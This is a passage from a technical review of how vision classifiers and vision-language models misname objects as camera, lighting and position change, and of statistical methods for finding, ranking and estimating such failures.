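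Errors caused by a badly made mesh could be mistaken for sensitivity in the model. The researchers therefore used CMA-ES to look for scenes that raised the probability of the correct class, the opposite of a failure search. AlexNet labelled 98.6% of the meshes correctly in at least one scene, and ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 each labelled 99.5% correctly. None of the three models recognised the remaining five meshes, which were mostly long objects, such as a bullet train and a chain, that look tiny even at the closest permitted distance. When the researchers let the camera come closer, ViT-B/16 recognised all five.

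This check is easy to pass, because one correct label is enough and the search could restart up to ten times, with 100 rounds each time. Most meshes needed far fewer rounds, with a median of seven for ViT-B/16. Passing the check shows that an object has at least one good view, but not that a person could name it in every other view.

### Regressing the margin on the scene

For the main experiment, the researchers chose 100 of the 560 classes, spread across 20 groups of related meanings. They drew 5,000 scenes per mesh by Latin hypercube sampling from these ranges:

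| Part of the scene | Parameters and ranges |
|---|---|
| Camera | direction (full circle), elevation (half circle), distance (1 to 8), roll (full circle) |
| Light | direction (full circle), elevation (half circle), power (0.1 to 1) |
| Background | hue (full colour circle), saturation (0 to 1) |

They then computed the decision margin of 20 networks on these images and fitted a straight-line model for each pair of network and mesh:

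y ≈ Σ_p β_p θ_p.

Here y is the margin, θ_p is a scene parameter and β_p is its coefficient. Before fitting, they rescaled the margin and the parameters to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They replaced full-circle parameters with their sine and cosine.

Suppose the coefficient for distance is −0.4 (an invented figure). Distances spread evenly from 1 to 8 have a standard deviation of about 2, so moving the camera back by 2 units lowers the margin by 0.4 of the margin's standard deviation on average. The parameters are almost uncorrelated in a Latin hypercube sample, so the coefficient is also roughly the correlation between distance and margin. Distance alone would account for about 0.4², or 16%, of the variation in the margin.

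A straight line can miss an effect completely. If the margin is −1 from far below the mug, +1 from the side and −1 from far above, the best-fitting straight line is flat, even though whether the label is right depends on elevation. Galella and colleagues therefore fitted another model that added the squares and pairwise products of the parameters.

Camera distance had the largest average coefficient in the linear model, and the margin fell as the camera moved away. Roll, background saturation and camera elevation also had considerable effects, while the three lighting parameters mattered less. Elevation had a much stronger effect in the model with squared terms, because the margin drops steeply at very high and very low angles. Distance and elevation were among the top three parameters for all 20 networks, regardless of their accuracy on ImageNet.

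Networks with the same accuracy can be sensitive to different scene changes. GoogLeNet and ResNet-18 both label 69.8% of ImageNet's evaluation photographs correctly and are about equally accurate on the MAPS images, but they differ markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation and light power, so their accuracy figures would not help someone choose between them for a dim warehouse. ConvNeXt's sensitivities resembled those of the transformers more than those of older convolutional networks.

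The ranking of the parameters depends on their ranges. If the camera could move only between 1 and 2, the standard deviation of distance would be a seventh as large, and its coefficient would shrink too. The lamp's power never fell below a tenth of its maximum, and each scene had only one lamp, so the weaker effect of lighting may not hold in near darkness or under several coloured lamps.

Greater distance also leaves less information about the object in the picture. An object 224 pixels wide at a distance of 1 would be roughly 28 pixels wide at a distance of 8, which is less than the width of two ViT-B/16 patches. Some errors at that size may be excusable.

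The coefficients describe broad trends across thousands of scenes, so they can't show whether moving the camera by one degree will change a label. A margin that declines gradually on average may still rise and fall sharply between neighbouring views.

All 20 networks were trained on ImageNet-1k, the usual version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Their shared weakness could therefore come from ImageNet's photographs, or distant objects and steep angles could be hard for any viewer. Comparing these networks with one another cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

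### Errors with no clear pattern

By contrast, Madan and colleagues saw no strong pattern when they plotted the camera positions, viewing targets, tilts and lens angles of the images that their networks had mislabelled. Even upside-down views did not stand out. The results were similar for several kinds of network.

The disagreement most likely comes from the training images. Madan and colleagues placed the training cameras evenly around each object, made every tilt equally likely and rendered 1,000 pictures per object, so their networks had no rare views to fail on. The MAPS networks learned from photographs, in which some views are far more common than others.

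There is some direct evidence of this imbalance. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the photographs were close-ups with the face in the centre. They also report strong biases in the position and size of objects across ImageNet. An object's size in the frame depends partly on camera distance, so these findings support the explanation for distance. The explanation is less certain for camera elevation. Galella and colleagues write only that the distances and elevations at which classifiers fail are "presumably" rare in the training data.

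The lens angles in Madan and colleagues' scenes ranged from 35° to 100°. At a given distance, an object looks almost four times as wide at the narrowest angle as at the widest, but the errors showed no clear pattern across lens angles. A network that saw objects at every size in training may therefore have little extra trouble with objects that appear small, at least within this range.

However, the two experiments also differ in that Madan and colleagues used 11 categories, removed the objects' normal textures and judged the plots by eye. If the error rate rose from 20% to 30% across the range of distances, a regression would easily detect it, but someone looking at a plot might miss it. A direct test would be to train the same network once on evenly spread views and once on views distributed like photographs, then run the MAPS regression on both versions. Neither team did this, so the explanation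 is plausible but untested.

### Gaps in the training data

If rare views cause failures, a network should be less stable on images that differ from its training photographs. Azulay and Weiss tested this by moving the crop of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by one pixel. They measured how typical each image was by its average similarity to the ten most similar training images, using features from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet50. The shift changed the label nearly 30% of the time for the least typical images and almost never for the most typical ones. Three networks gave similar results.

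They also shrank photographs and placed them inside a larger frame. When the photograph nearly filled the frame, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. When the photograph was only about 100 pixels wide, the label changed about 30% of the time for the two more modern networks. In separate experiments on CIFAR-10, training a network on shrunken and shifted copies of images made it more stable mainly on images altered in the same way.

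Results for rotated objects fit this account. Ollikka and colleagues describe earlier work by Abbas and Deny in which networks trained on photographs rotated in the picture plane handled such rotations well but still had trouble recognising objects rotated in depth.

The typicality test partly depends on the networks, because it uses ResNet50's features to determine which images are typical. An image may also be atypical because it is cluttered or the object is small. Either could make the image harder to label, even if the training set contained many similar images.

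Adding more photographs does not reliably prevent these failures. SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, correctly named only 70.1% of Ollikka and colleagues' rotated objects when choosing between two names. Even that many images may leave gaps, since people may photograph chairs from the same few angles. Such gaps may explain where failures are most common, but they do not explain why CMA-Search still found failures inside Madan and colleagues' evenly sampled training distribution.

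### Correct images near a class boundary

Madan and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that in data with many dimensions, most points lie close to a true class boundary, where the correct name changes, so a network that places this boundary slightly wrong will have errors near most of its correct answers. Their theory concerns the true boundary, not the one the network has learned, which lies wherever its decision margin is zero. Closeness to the learned boundary would explain little, because it is almost the same as having a failure nearby.

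Their clearest evidence comes from artificial data, in which each point was a list of 20, 100 or 500 numbers instead of a picture. Every number lay between −10 and 10 in one class and between 20 and 40 in the other, so any single number is enough to tell the classes apart.

The more numbers each point has, the more likely it is to lie near an edge of its class. One number from the first class has a 10% chance of falling within 1 unit of either end of its range. The chance that at least one of n numbers does so is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 88% for 20 numbers and 99.997% for 100. So many different combinations of numbers can be near an edge that the training set contains few examples of each.

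The networks labelled more than 99% of new points correctly, but CMA-Search found an error near almost every correct point unless the training set was very large. Going from 20 numbers per point to 100 raised the training data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. With 500 numbers per point, even 10 million training points were not enough.

The researchers then plotted flat slices through the data. Near the edge of the class, correct labels gave way cleanly to a continuous region of errors, and there were no isolated spikes of error among the correct points. Such spikes would have suggested that the network had learned an unnecessarily jagged function, which training for smoothness might fix.

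Another result from the same data complicates the theory. Madan and colleagues took a robust network for 20-number points and repeated its training with one source of randomness changed at a time:

| What changed | Search success rate |
|---|---|
| Randomness in the search itself | 14% |
| Random order of training steps | 22% |
| A new sample of training data | 8% |
| New random starting weights | 99% |

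The true boundary was the same in every row. It may allow errors near the edge, but the starting weights largely determined whether this network made them.

The rendered images provide much weaker evidence. Errors among them often lie close to correctly classified images, as the theory predicts, but jagged spikes could produce the same result. The researchers could not draw similar slices for the renders because nobody can say exactly where one category of images ends and another begins.

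The theory is also difficult to apply to camera moves, because the searches changed only the camera or the lamps. A mug remained a mug throughout, so no step crossed a true boundary between mugs and buckets. The theory can still apply if some pictures of mugs closely resemble pictures of buckets, for example from an accidental viewpoint, but the experiments on rendered objects did not measure this resemblance.

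Alcorn and colleagues' results give some indirect support to the idea of clean borders. When a traffic object was labelled correctly in one pose, it was usually also labelled correctly in a small region of nearby poses, which would be unlikely if errors were scattered everywhere as narrow spikes.

### Moving an object across the picture

An object's position in the frame can matter a great deal to object detectors, even though sliding the object sideways reveals no new surface. In *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Amir Rosenfeld, Richard Zemel and John Tsotsos cut an object out of one photograph, pasted it into another and moved it around. A detector missed an elephant in many parts of a living room, and slight changes in the elephant's position could change how the detector identified both the elephant and other objects.

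Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* reports that when the elephant appeared, the detector called a chair a couch, called the elephant a chair, and stopped detecting some objects it had found before. A change elsewhere in the scene can therefore cause an error about an object, and a test that renders each object alone will never reveal this kind of error.

A picture of a living room with an elephant pasted into it is unrealistic because the elephant has no proper shadow, it may cover other objects, and elephants are rarely in living rooms. This could explain why the detector struggled with the picture, but it explains less well why the detector's answer changed between neighbouring positions, where the elephant was equally out of place.

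#### How a network loses track of position

Azulay and Weiss traced much of the sensitivity to small shifts to subsampling. A convolutional network saves work by keeping only some of the values in a layer, such as every second one. Suppose a filter responds with a 1 where it finds the mug's handle and a 0 everywhere else. This example, adapted from theirs, shows the same handle in two positions one step apart:

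| Step | First position | Second position |
|---|---|---|
| Filter responses | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| Keep every second value | 0 0 0 0 (sum 0) | 0 1 0 0 (sum 1) |
| Blur the original responses instead | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
| Then keep every second value | 0 4 4 0 (sum 8) | 1 6 1 0 (sum 8) |
| Then set values of 5 or less to zero | 0 0 0 0 (sum 0) | 0 6 0 0 (sum 6) |

Without blurring, subsampling drops the handle in one position and keeps it in the other. Blurring spreads the handle's signal over several values, so the sums match after subsampling. The step in the last row resembles one that networks apply after most filters, and it makes the sums differ again, so blurring can reduce the problem without removing it. By its deepest layers, InceptionResNetV2 keeps about one value in 60 along each direction, so the theory guarantees an unchanged answer for only one in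 3,600 (60²) possible shifts.

Measurements inside the networks support this explanation. When Azulay and Weiss trained simple classifiers on features from early layers, a one-pixel shift changed less than 5% of labels. The share was larger for deeper layers. They also trained a network without subsampling on CIFAR-10. Shifts never changed its labels, and its accuracy was roughly 80%, about the same as an ordinary network's. This is strong evidence that subsampling is a cause, although such a network takes too much computation for large images.

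Subsampling makes a network sensitive to position, and training teaches it to ignore position only in images similar to those it was trained on. Even networks with built-in blurring changed their label up to about 20% of the time on the least typical photographs. This explanation doesn't cover a camera that rises above the mug, because that movement also changes which surfaces are visible.

#### Small shifts in newer networks

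Shifman and Weiss repeated the test on newer networks with realistic shifts, in which part of the scene leaves the frame and a new strip enters. The table gives the percentage of images whose label changed after a random shift, and the percentage whose label changed after the worst permitted shift.

| Network | Random, 1 pixel | Random, 9 pixels | Worst, 1 pixel | Worst, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
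| ResNet50 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 13.6 | 30.2 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 9.5 | 14.6 | 34.8 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 15.8 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 14.4 |
| AFC | 1.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 12.3 |

Shifman and Weiss's headline figure, that a one-pixel shift affects about 40% of images, measures changes in features, not labels. They used each network's features to find the picture most similar to each image among 1,300 of the same class, and counted how often some one-pixel shift changed the match. Label changes were much rarer.

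AFC is a convolutional network designed to avoid the subsampling problem. Its output stays exactly the same when a shift moves pixels off one side of the picture and back in on the other. The changes in its row must therefore come from the strips of scene that enter and leave. AFC does better than the other networks for one-pixel shifts, but only slightly better than the large ConvNeXt for nine-pixel shifts. For larger shifts, changes at the edge of the frame may matter as much as subsampling.

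Shifman and Weiss also tried a remedy that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the image, and the network receives only the highest-scoring one. After a small shift, the same crop usually still has the highest score, so the network receives identical pixels. For DINOv2, this lowered the worst-case figure for one-pixel shifts from 6.6% to 1.3% but reduced accuracy by about 1.5 points.

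Vision transformers have a related difficulty because a one-pixel shift changes the contents of almost every patch. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the patch grid as a separate source of instability and averages a model's outputs over several grid positions. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) reports that vision transformers are more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks, and redesigns the transformer to reduce this sensitivity. Yet DINOv2, itself a vision transformer, changed its label less than half as often as ResNet50, so the type of network alone does not determine how often labels change. DINOv2's training or size must make up for some of the difference.

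### Vision-language models

The classifiers in MAPS poorly represent current vision-language models, which learn from far more varied images. Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover position, rotation, distance and viewpoint separately, but none of those described here measures how the leading models of late 2026 name one object as the camera moves in small steps.

*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the naming task. It tested 21 models on identifying objects from 90 classes while the object's position, size, rotation or surroundings changed. GPT-4o was right 31.5% of the time when position varied, 29.8% when rotation varied and 31.9% when size varied. Most of the other models scored below 10% on position. Accuracy fell as objects became smaller, then levelled off, and it was higher for objects near the edges of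 the picture than for those in the centre.

These accuracies are surprisingly low for models that can answer much harder questions about images, so the way the test presented objects or marked answers may partly explain them. InternVL-Mono and LLaMA3.2-11B-V have identical accuracies in all eight tests, which is probably an error in the published results. A model can also get a high consistency score while being mostly wrong. Phi3-Vision scored a perfect 100 for consistency under rotation but named only 1.8% of the objects correctly, much like model C, which called the mug a bucket in every view.

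Models differ widely on unusual poses. In Ollikka and colleagues' test with two possible names, Gemini 1.5 Pro and SigLIP were both 98.0% accurate on upright objects, but on rotated objects Gemini scored 96.6% and SigLIP 84.0%. As in MAPS, models with equal accuracy on ordinary views differed in their sensitivity to unusual ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 94.1% to 62.5%. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and have successors, but Gemini's results show that failure on unusual poses is not inevitable.

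Rotating the image has a milder effect. When Rosenfeld and colleagues rotated images by 30° in either direction, at least one answer changed for 15% of images with GPT-4o and 16% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of their questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, depend on orientation, so not every change was an error. The larger Qwen2.5-VL model was more consistent than the smaller one. Across all the image changes they tried, including pasted text, the answer changed at least once for 36% of images with the larger model and 52% with the smaller.

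Objects look smaller as the camera moves away, and newer models still have trouble with small objects. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026), the best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 59%, compared with 85% for people and 25% for guessing. The test mixes several tasks, so these scores don't measure how often models misname distant objects.

*4MT-VLM* (2026) tests whether models can recognise a place after the camera has moved around it by at least 45°. None of 14 open-weight models, with between 1 billion and 235 billion parameters, scored above 31%, where guessing would give 25%. In one comparison, increasing a model's size from 2 billion to 38 billion parameters raised accuracy from 25% to 65% when the viewpoint stayed the same, but did not help when it changed. Matching places after a large camera move is different from naming an object after a small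 scene change, but the result is still a reason not to assume that larger models will handle new viewpoints better.

These failures may come partly from how the models combine vision and language. Fan and colleagues argue that the main weakness is the component that passes image features to the language model, which does not keep an object's meaning stable when its appearance changes. They also trained models on artificial data and concluded that the failures came more from the design than from a shortage of examples.

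Separate evidence indicates that the image-processing part retains information about the camera. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) rendered pairs of spheres from different directions and used a simple linear formula to estimate the viewing direction from the features of eight models. For seven of them, including CLIP and SigLIP, the average error was 6° to 8°, even for camera positions outside the range used to fit the formula. A model can therefore hold information about viewpoint that it does not use when naming an object, though Ding did not test naming. The pattern was also less uniform for scanned household objects than for spheres.

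## Choosing focused test images from known failures

Suppose a search has found a view of the mug that the classifier labels a bucket, and the tester can test 200 more pictures. Which pictures to use depends on whether the tester wants to find more failures, work out what caused this one, or estimate how often the classifier fails. More failures are most likely to be found among pictures similar to the known failure. To find the cause, the tester needs pictures that differ in only one respect, including some that the classifier gets right. To estimate the failure rate, the tester needs scenes sampled without regard to earlier results, and the classifier will get most of those right.

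A focused test set consists of images that earlier results suggest the model is likely to misclassify. The formal definitions in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) show why such a set is good for finding failures but bad for estimating how often they occur. Let A(S) be the model's accuracy on a chosen set S of fixed size, and A(T) its accuracy on the whole collection T. A tester minimizes A(S) to find failures and |A(S) − A(T)| to estimate accuracy. Suppose the model misclassifies 50 of 1,000 images and the tester can label only 50. The ideal set for finding failures is the 50 misclassified images, on which accuracy is 0%. The ideal set for estimation includes only two or three of them, so its accuracy is close to the 95% for the whole collection.

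Zhang and colleagues compared 15 selection methods in 1,640 experiments. Methods that favour varied inputs estimated accuracy better than methods designed to estimate it. The image tests used handwritten digits and a driving dataset, so the ranking may not carry over to views of an object.

The number of failures in a set is also a poor measure of how many faults it reveals, because 100 wrong labels can have one cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore also grouped the wrongly labelled inputs by their features and counted each group as one fault. With this method, 20 failures from five groups count as five faults, while 100 failures from one group count as one.

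### Error tables

An error table lists the failures a search has found, with one row per failure and one column per property of the scene. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built such tables for squeezeDet, an object detector for driving. Their program pasted one to three cars onto a road photograph and varied 14 settings, including the cars' positions and the picture's brightness. An image counted as a failure if precision (the share of the detector's boxes that were right) or recall (the share of cars it found) was below 75%.

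The researchers analysed the table in two ways. For properties without a natural order, such as car model or type of road, they counted which combinations occurred most often. Of 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with a white car driving away and the other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads.

A table that contains only failures can't support that conclusion. Here are invented figures for 200 pictures of the mug, 40 of them failures:

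| Property | Failures with it | Successes with it | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden table | 30 of 40 | 120 of 160 | 20% | 20% |
| Interior visible | 24 of 40 | 36 of 160 | 40% | 11% |

The wooden table appears in more failures than the visible interior only because it appears in most of the pictures, and it doesn't affect the failure rate. Similarly, the white-car combination's appearance in 13 of 500 failures is notable only if it makes up much less than 2.6% of all the pictures the program generates. A tester can avoid this problem by recording successes too.

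For properties with a natural order, such as brightness, Dreossi and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the failures are most spread out. The first car's sideways position had the highest value, 0.74. When describing the method, they say a high value means that the property hardly matters, because failures occur across its whole range, but when discussing the results, they say it means that the detector is sensitive to the property. The first interpretation is closer to what the calculation measures, although a property can also be widely spread among the failures because the program varied it widely.

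A table can guide a search even if it explains little. Dreossi and colleagues restricted their program to the cars, roads and settings that stood out in the table, then counted the failures in 10,000 attempts:

| Way of choosing scenes | Failures in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Random | 103 |
| Random, with a minimum distance between failures | 96 |
| Halton sequence | 287 |
| Guided by the error table | 329 |

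The table found about three times as many failures as random sampling, but only 15% more than the Halton sequence. A Halton sequence is a fixed list of points that fills a space evenly and makes no use of earlier results. It should hit failures about as often as random sampling does, yet it found 287 to random sampling's 103, a gap much too large to be chance. The paper also reports that finding one failure took 92 seconds on average with the Halton sequence and 30 seconds with random sampling, which would make random sampling the faster method. These inconsistencies make the comparison weak evidence for any particular method.

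Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, made error tables part of a general testing toolkit. A tester can study the table after a search or use it to guide the search as it runs. The toolkit can select images from the table at random, select those most similar to each other, or generate new ones from the principal components. Similar images help a tester study one fault closely but are poor for finding others.

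In one demonstration, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was to change lanes when they were less than 15 metres away. VerifAI varied the objects' positions and directions, the broken-down vehicle's colour, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found a scene in which the network missed the cones, and the car changed lanes too late and crashed. The researchers attributed the miss to the orange vehicle behind the cones. This is plausible, since the cones were orange too, but the search had varied several things at once. Rendering the same scene with a blue vehicle would test the explanation directly.

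### Changing one part of a failing scene

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this kind of test systematically using Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes in which some details are fixed and others random. They started from an image of one car, seen from behind at a slight angle, in which squeezeDet reported three cars, giving it a precision of 33.3%. They then wrote programs that kept most of the scene and varied the rest, and generated 150 images from each.

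| What varied | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original image) | 33.3% |
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Small changes to position, direction and colour | 62.8% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, with the same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| Position, with the same viewing angle and the car close | 52.4% |
| Position and viewing angle | 67.5% |

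If precision rises when a property varies, the original value of that property probably contributed to the failure. Changing the car's model and colour helped most, and changing the background helped least. In later rounds, letting the viewing angle vary raised precision from 58.9% to 67.5%, while keeping the car close lowered it from 58.9% to 52.4%. The researchers concluded that the car's model, closeness and viewing angle all contributed to the failure. They then described a broader class of scenes, those with cars close to the camera, from which they could generate any number of new images.

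The original image is a poor baseline because the researchers chose it for its failure. Almost any change to an unusually bad case will improve the average, so the rise from 33.3% to 50.5% doesn't show that the background mattered. Comparing the variants with each other is better, but if precision has a standard deviation of about 30 points across images, each average has a margin of error of about 5 points, so a difference of 6 points is only suggestive.

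One result also suggests that the properties interact. Varying the model and colour gave 80.3%, but varying the background as well gave only 61.3%. The original background may have been easy for most other cars. Changing one property at a time cannot reveal such combinations. Leclerc and colleagues varied two together and found that their classifier usually recognized an orange at twice its normal size, but failed at that size in one brightly lit mountain scene.

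Writing these programs by hand takes effort. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (2019) automates part of the work by deriving rules that describe when a detector succeeds or fails, then generating new Scenic images that fit the rules.

### From a heatmap to liquids in a mug

Leclerc and colleagues' mug experiment shows how a tester can get from a pattern of failures to a controlled test. Their software, 3DB, records which point on the object's surface each pixel shows. They used this to colour each part of the mug by the classifier's accuracy on the pictures in which that part was visible. The heatmap showed that accuracy was low when the mug's interior was visible.

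The heatmap alone could not show that the mug's interior caused the errors. The interior is visible mainly from above, so high camera positions might have caused them instead.

The experiment with coffee, water and milk directly tested how the contents affected the label, using only viewpoints from which the interior was visible. Because the camera stayed still while the liquid changed, any change of label at a given viewpoint had to come from the liquid. The label stayed constant for only 20.7% of viewpoints.

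This is good evidence that the contents affect the label, but the size of the effect is harder to judge. A viewpoint counts as inconsistent if even one mixture changes the label, so a finer grid of mixtures tends to make more viewpoints count as inconsistent. If each of ten mixtures had an independent 15% chance of producing a different label, only about 20% of viewpoints would keep the same label throughout. That label may also be wrong every time, which is a real possibility for a mug that this classifier rarely recognized.

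The explanation that the classifier had learned to expect coffee in mugs is less certain. Coffee is also the darkest of the three liquids, so the classifier may instead respond to a dark disc inside a white rim. Filling the mug with a bright green liquid and with a black solid might separate the two explanations. Another dark liquid would not, because it would look like coffee.

In the same team's test of 408 backgrounds, accuracy was highest against skies, fields and mountains, and lowest against indoor and city scenes. Plausible guesses need checking, because a classifier that uses the surroundings as a clue should recognize a mug more easily indoors than in a field. The researchers then measured how many edges each background contained and found that the classifier failed more often on the more complicated ones. Clutter apparently reduced accuracy more than a familiar setting improved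 it.

### Ranking images without labels

All these methods start from known failures in scenes whose contents the tester controls. But a tester with a million unlabelled photographs and enough money to label 500 of them has to guess which ones the model got wrong.

The simplest guesses use the softmax values. A tester can rank images by the highest value, with the lowest first, or by the gap between the top two values. DeepGini instead uses 1 − Σ p_i², which is larger when the values are spread over more classes. These scores can disagree:

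| Softmax values | Highest value | Gap between top two | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40, 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The gap makes the first image look riskier, while DeepGini makes the second look riskier. *MetaSel* (2025) describes mixed results in which DeepGini does not consistently beat the highest softmax value. These scores are still standard baselines. *CAFD* (2026) keeps them and drops several more elaborate methods as ineffective, including neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network a set of tests activates.

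#### Transformed copies

A different approach is to change the image slightly and see whether the answer changes. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, made five altered copies of each image: mirrored, slightly blurred, grey, with higher contrast, and with adjusted brightness. They measured disagreement between the softmax values p for the original and q for a copy using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

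D(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/q_i),

which is zero when the two sets of values are identical.

Suppose the classifier gives a picture of the mug the values 0.7 for "coffee mug", 0.2 for "bucket" and 0.1 for "pill bottle". If the mirrored copy gets 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.21. If it gets 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.007. Ranking by disagreement puts the first case well ahead of the second, while ranking by confidence ties them because the original picture has the same values in both.

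The researchers scored each ranking by the chance that it places a randomly chosen error ahead of a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. These are the results for a classifier that was about 72% accurate on STL-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes:

| Ranking method | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest softmax value | 0.807 |
| Disagreement with the mirrored copy | 0.809 |
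| Disagreement with the grey copy | 0.708 |
| Small network trained to predict errors, original image only | 0.813 |
| The same, with all five copies | 0.846 |

Disagreement alone was therefore no better than confidence. It became useful when a second network combined the classifier's scores for all the copies. That network must be trained on labelled examples of right and wrong answers, so the better result still depends on some labels. The copies helped less on ImageNet, where they raised the second network's score from 0.866 to 0.875.

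#### Video frames

Video naturally provides altered copies of the same scene. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan et al., 2020) presents a way for developers to write short checks that flag implausible model outputs. One check, "flicker", flags cases where a detector finds an object, loses it and finds it again within a short time. A similar check flags a label that changes and then changes back.

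On the earlier ten-position arc, this second check would raise two alarms for model B, which twice labeled the mug a bucket and then returned to the correct label. It would raise none for model A, whose label changed once and stayed wrong, or for model C, which was wrong throughout. The check is stricter than counting flips because a single change might mean that a different object has come into view.

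Kang and colleagues inspected 50 examples from each check to see how often the alarms were right. On street video, 96% of the flicker alarms involved a real detector error, as did 88% of the alarms from "appear", a related check for objects that show up only briefly. With 50 examples, the true rate for "appear" could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%. These figures don't cover errors that raised no alarm.

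The main advantage of these checks over confidence scores is that they can catch confident mistakes. Some of the errors they flagged were near the 94th percentile of confidence for all the detector's boxes, so a ranking by uncertainty would put them close to last. A missed object has no box, and therefore no confidence score, so the researchers used the average confidence of the boxes in surrounding frames.

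#### Several views of one scene

Siddiqui, Valentin and Nießner (2019), in *ViewAL*, used disagreement between camera positions. Their models performed segmentation, which means giving every pixel a class. Depth measurements and known camera positions let them match pixels that show the same point in a room. For each point, they averaged the class probabilities over all the views and calculated the entropy of the average:

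H(Q) = −Σ_c Q(c) ln Q(c).

Suppose a classifier gives a mug probabilities of 0.9 for "mug" and 0.1 for "bucket" in one view, and 0.1 and 0.9 in another. Each prediction is confident, with an entropy of 0.33. Their average is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two classes. But the average would be the same if the classifier gave 0.5 and 0.5 in both views, so the average's entropy does not distinguish disagreement between views from uncertainty in each one.

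Siddiqui and colleagues therefore used a second score to choose which view to label. It is the average divergence between one view's probabilities and those of the other views. If two views favour "mug" at 0.9 and a third favours "bucket" at 0.9, the third has an average divergence of 1.76, twice that of either of the first two. Someone still has to label the odd view out because it may be the correct one. After choosing a small patch of the image, the method excludes overlapping patches in other views so that one troublesome object can't use up the whole budget.

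The researchers compared ViewAL with nine other selection methods, including random choice and three simple confidence scores. They measured how much labelled data a model needed in training to reach 95% of the performance it achieved with all the labels:

| Collection | ViewAL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| SceneNet-RGBD (rendered rooms) | 7% | 14% |
| ScanNet (real rooms) | 17% | 27% |
| Matterport3D (real buildings) | 24% | 33% |

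All the methods did better than random choice. The results suggest that disagreement between views carries information that single-image confidence misses. But they measure how useful the chosen patches were for training, not the share of errors among them. The method also used 20 slightly different runs of the network for each image, which may account for part of the gain.

#### Recent comparisons

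Inconsistent answers and low confidence are both signs that more than one class fits an image about equally well. But a model can also be confidently and consistently wrong about an image unlike anything in its training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, combine two scores to cover both situations. They convert an image to features and, for each class, measure the distance from it needed to reach a fixed share of the training images. If the distances are 0.50 for mugs and 0.55 for buckets, the choice between them is doubtful. With distances of 2.0 and 4.0, "mug" is clearly the better answer, but the image is far from most of the mugs in the training data.

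Li and colleagues tested their method, DuFP, against 23 others on image and text data. It placed errors earlier in the ranking than any other method in 14 of 18 cases and came second in the other four. It needs the training data and the network's internal features, so it won't work on a chatbot that returns only text. The tests used ordinary, corrupted and deliberately manipulated inputs, not multiple views of one object, so they don't show whether disagreement between camera positions would rank errors better than DuFP.

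*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) looks for another kind of inconsistency by comparing a model's predictions at different stages of its training. It also describes EffiMAP, which alters both the model and the image and ranks images by how much the predictions vary.

A tester may prefer to choose classes before images. In *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2019) group images by the label a model gives them and record how often each neuron is active for each label. If the patterns for two labels are very similar, the model may confuse the classes. Across several models, an average of 72.6% of the pairs this method reported were real confusions. If "coffee mug" and "bucket" were such a pair, the tester could render mugs from the angles at which they look most like buckets.

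### Estimating the failure rate from a focused test set

A focused test set makes a model look worse than it is. Dreossi and colleagues' detector had a precision of 98.5% on 750 randomly generated images. Its precision was 61.7% on failures found by random sampling and 37.2% on failures found by a search guided by earlier results. The last two figures had to be low because those sets contained only images that the detector handled badly.

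When a set mixes failures and successes, the bias is less obvious but can still be large. Suppose that one region of scene space, such as all camera positions high above the mug, makes up 10% of the possible scenes. The classifier fails on 30% of scenes there and on 2% elsewhere. Its true failure rate is

0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.048, or 4.8%.

A tester who knows about the weak region draws 150 random scenes from inside it and 50 from outside. The tester can expect 45 failures inside and one outside. The raw failure rate is then 46 out of 200, or 23%, which is almost five times the true rate.

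To correct this, the tester calculates the rate separately for each region and weights it by the region's share of all scenes:

0.10 × (45/150) + 0.90 × (1/50) = 0.048.

This gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Each failure outside the region adds 1.8 percentage points to the estimate, 27 times as much as a failure inside it. The 50 outside scenes have a 36% chance of containing no failures, which would give an estimate of about 3.0%. Two failures would give about 6.6%.

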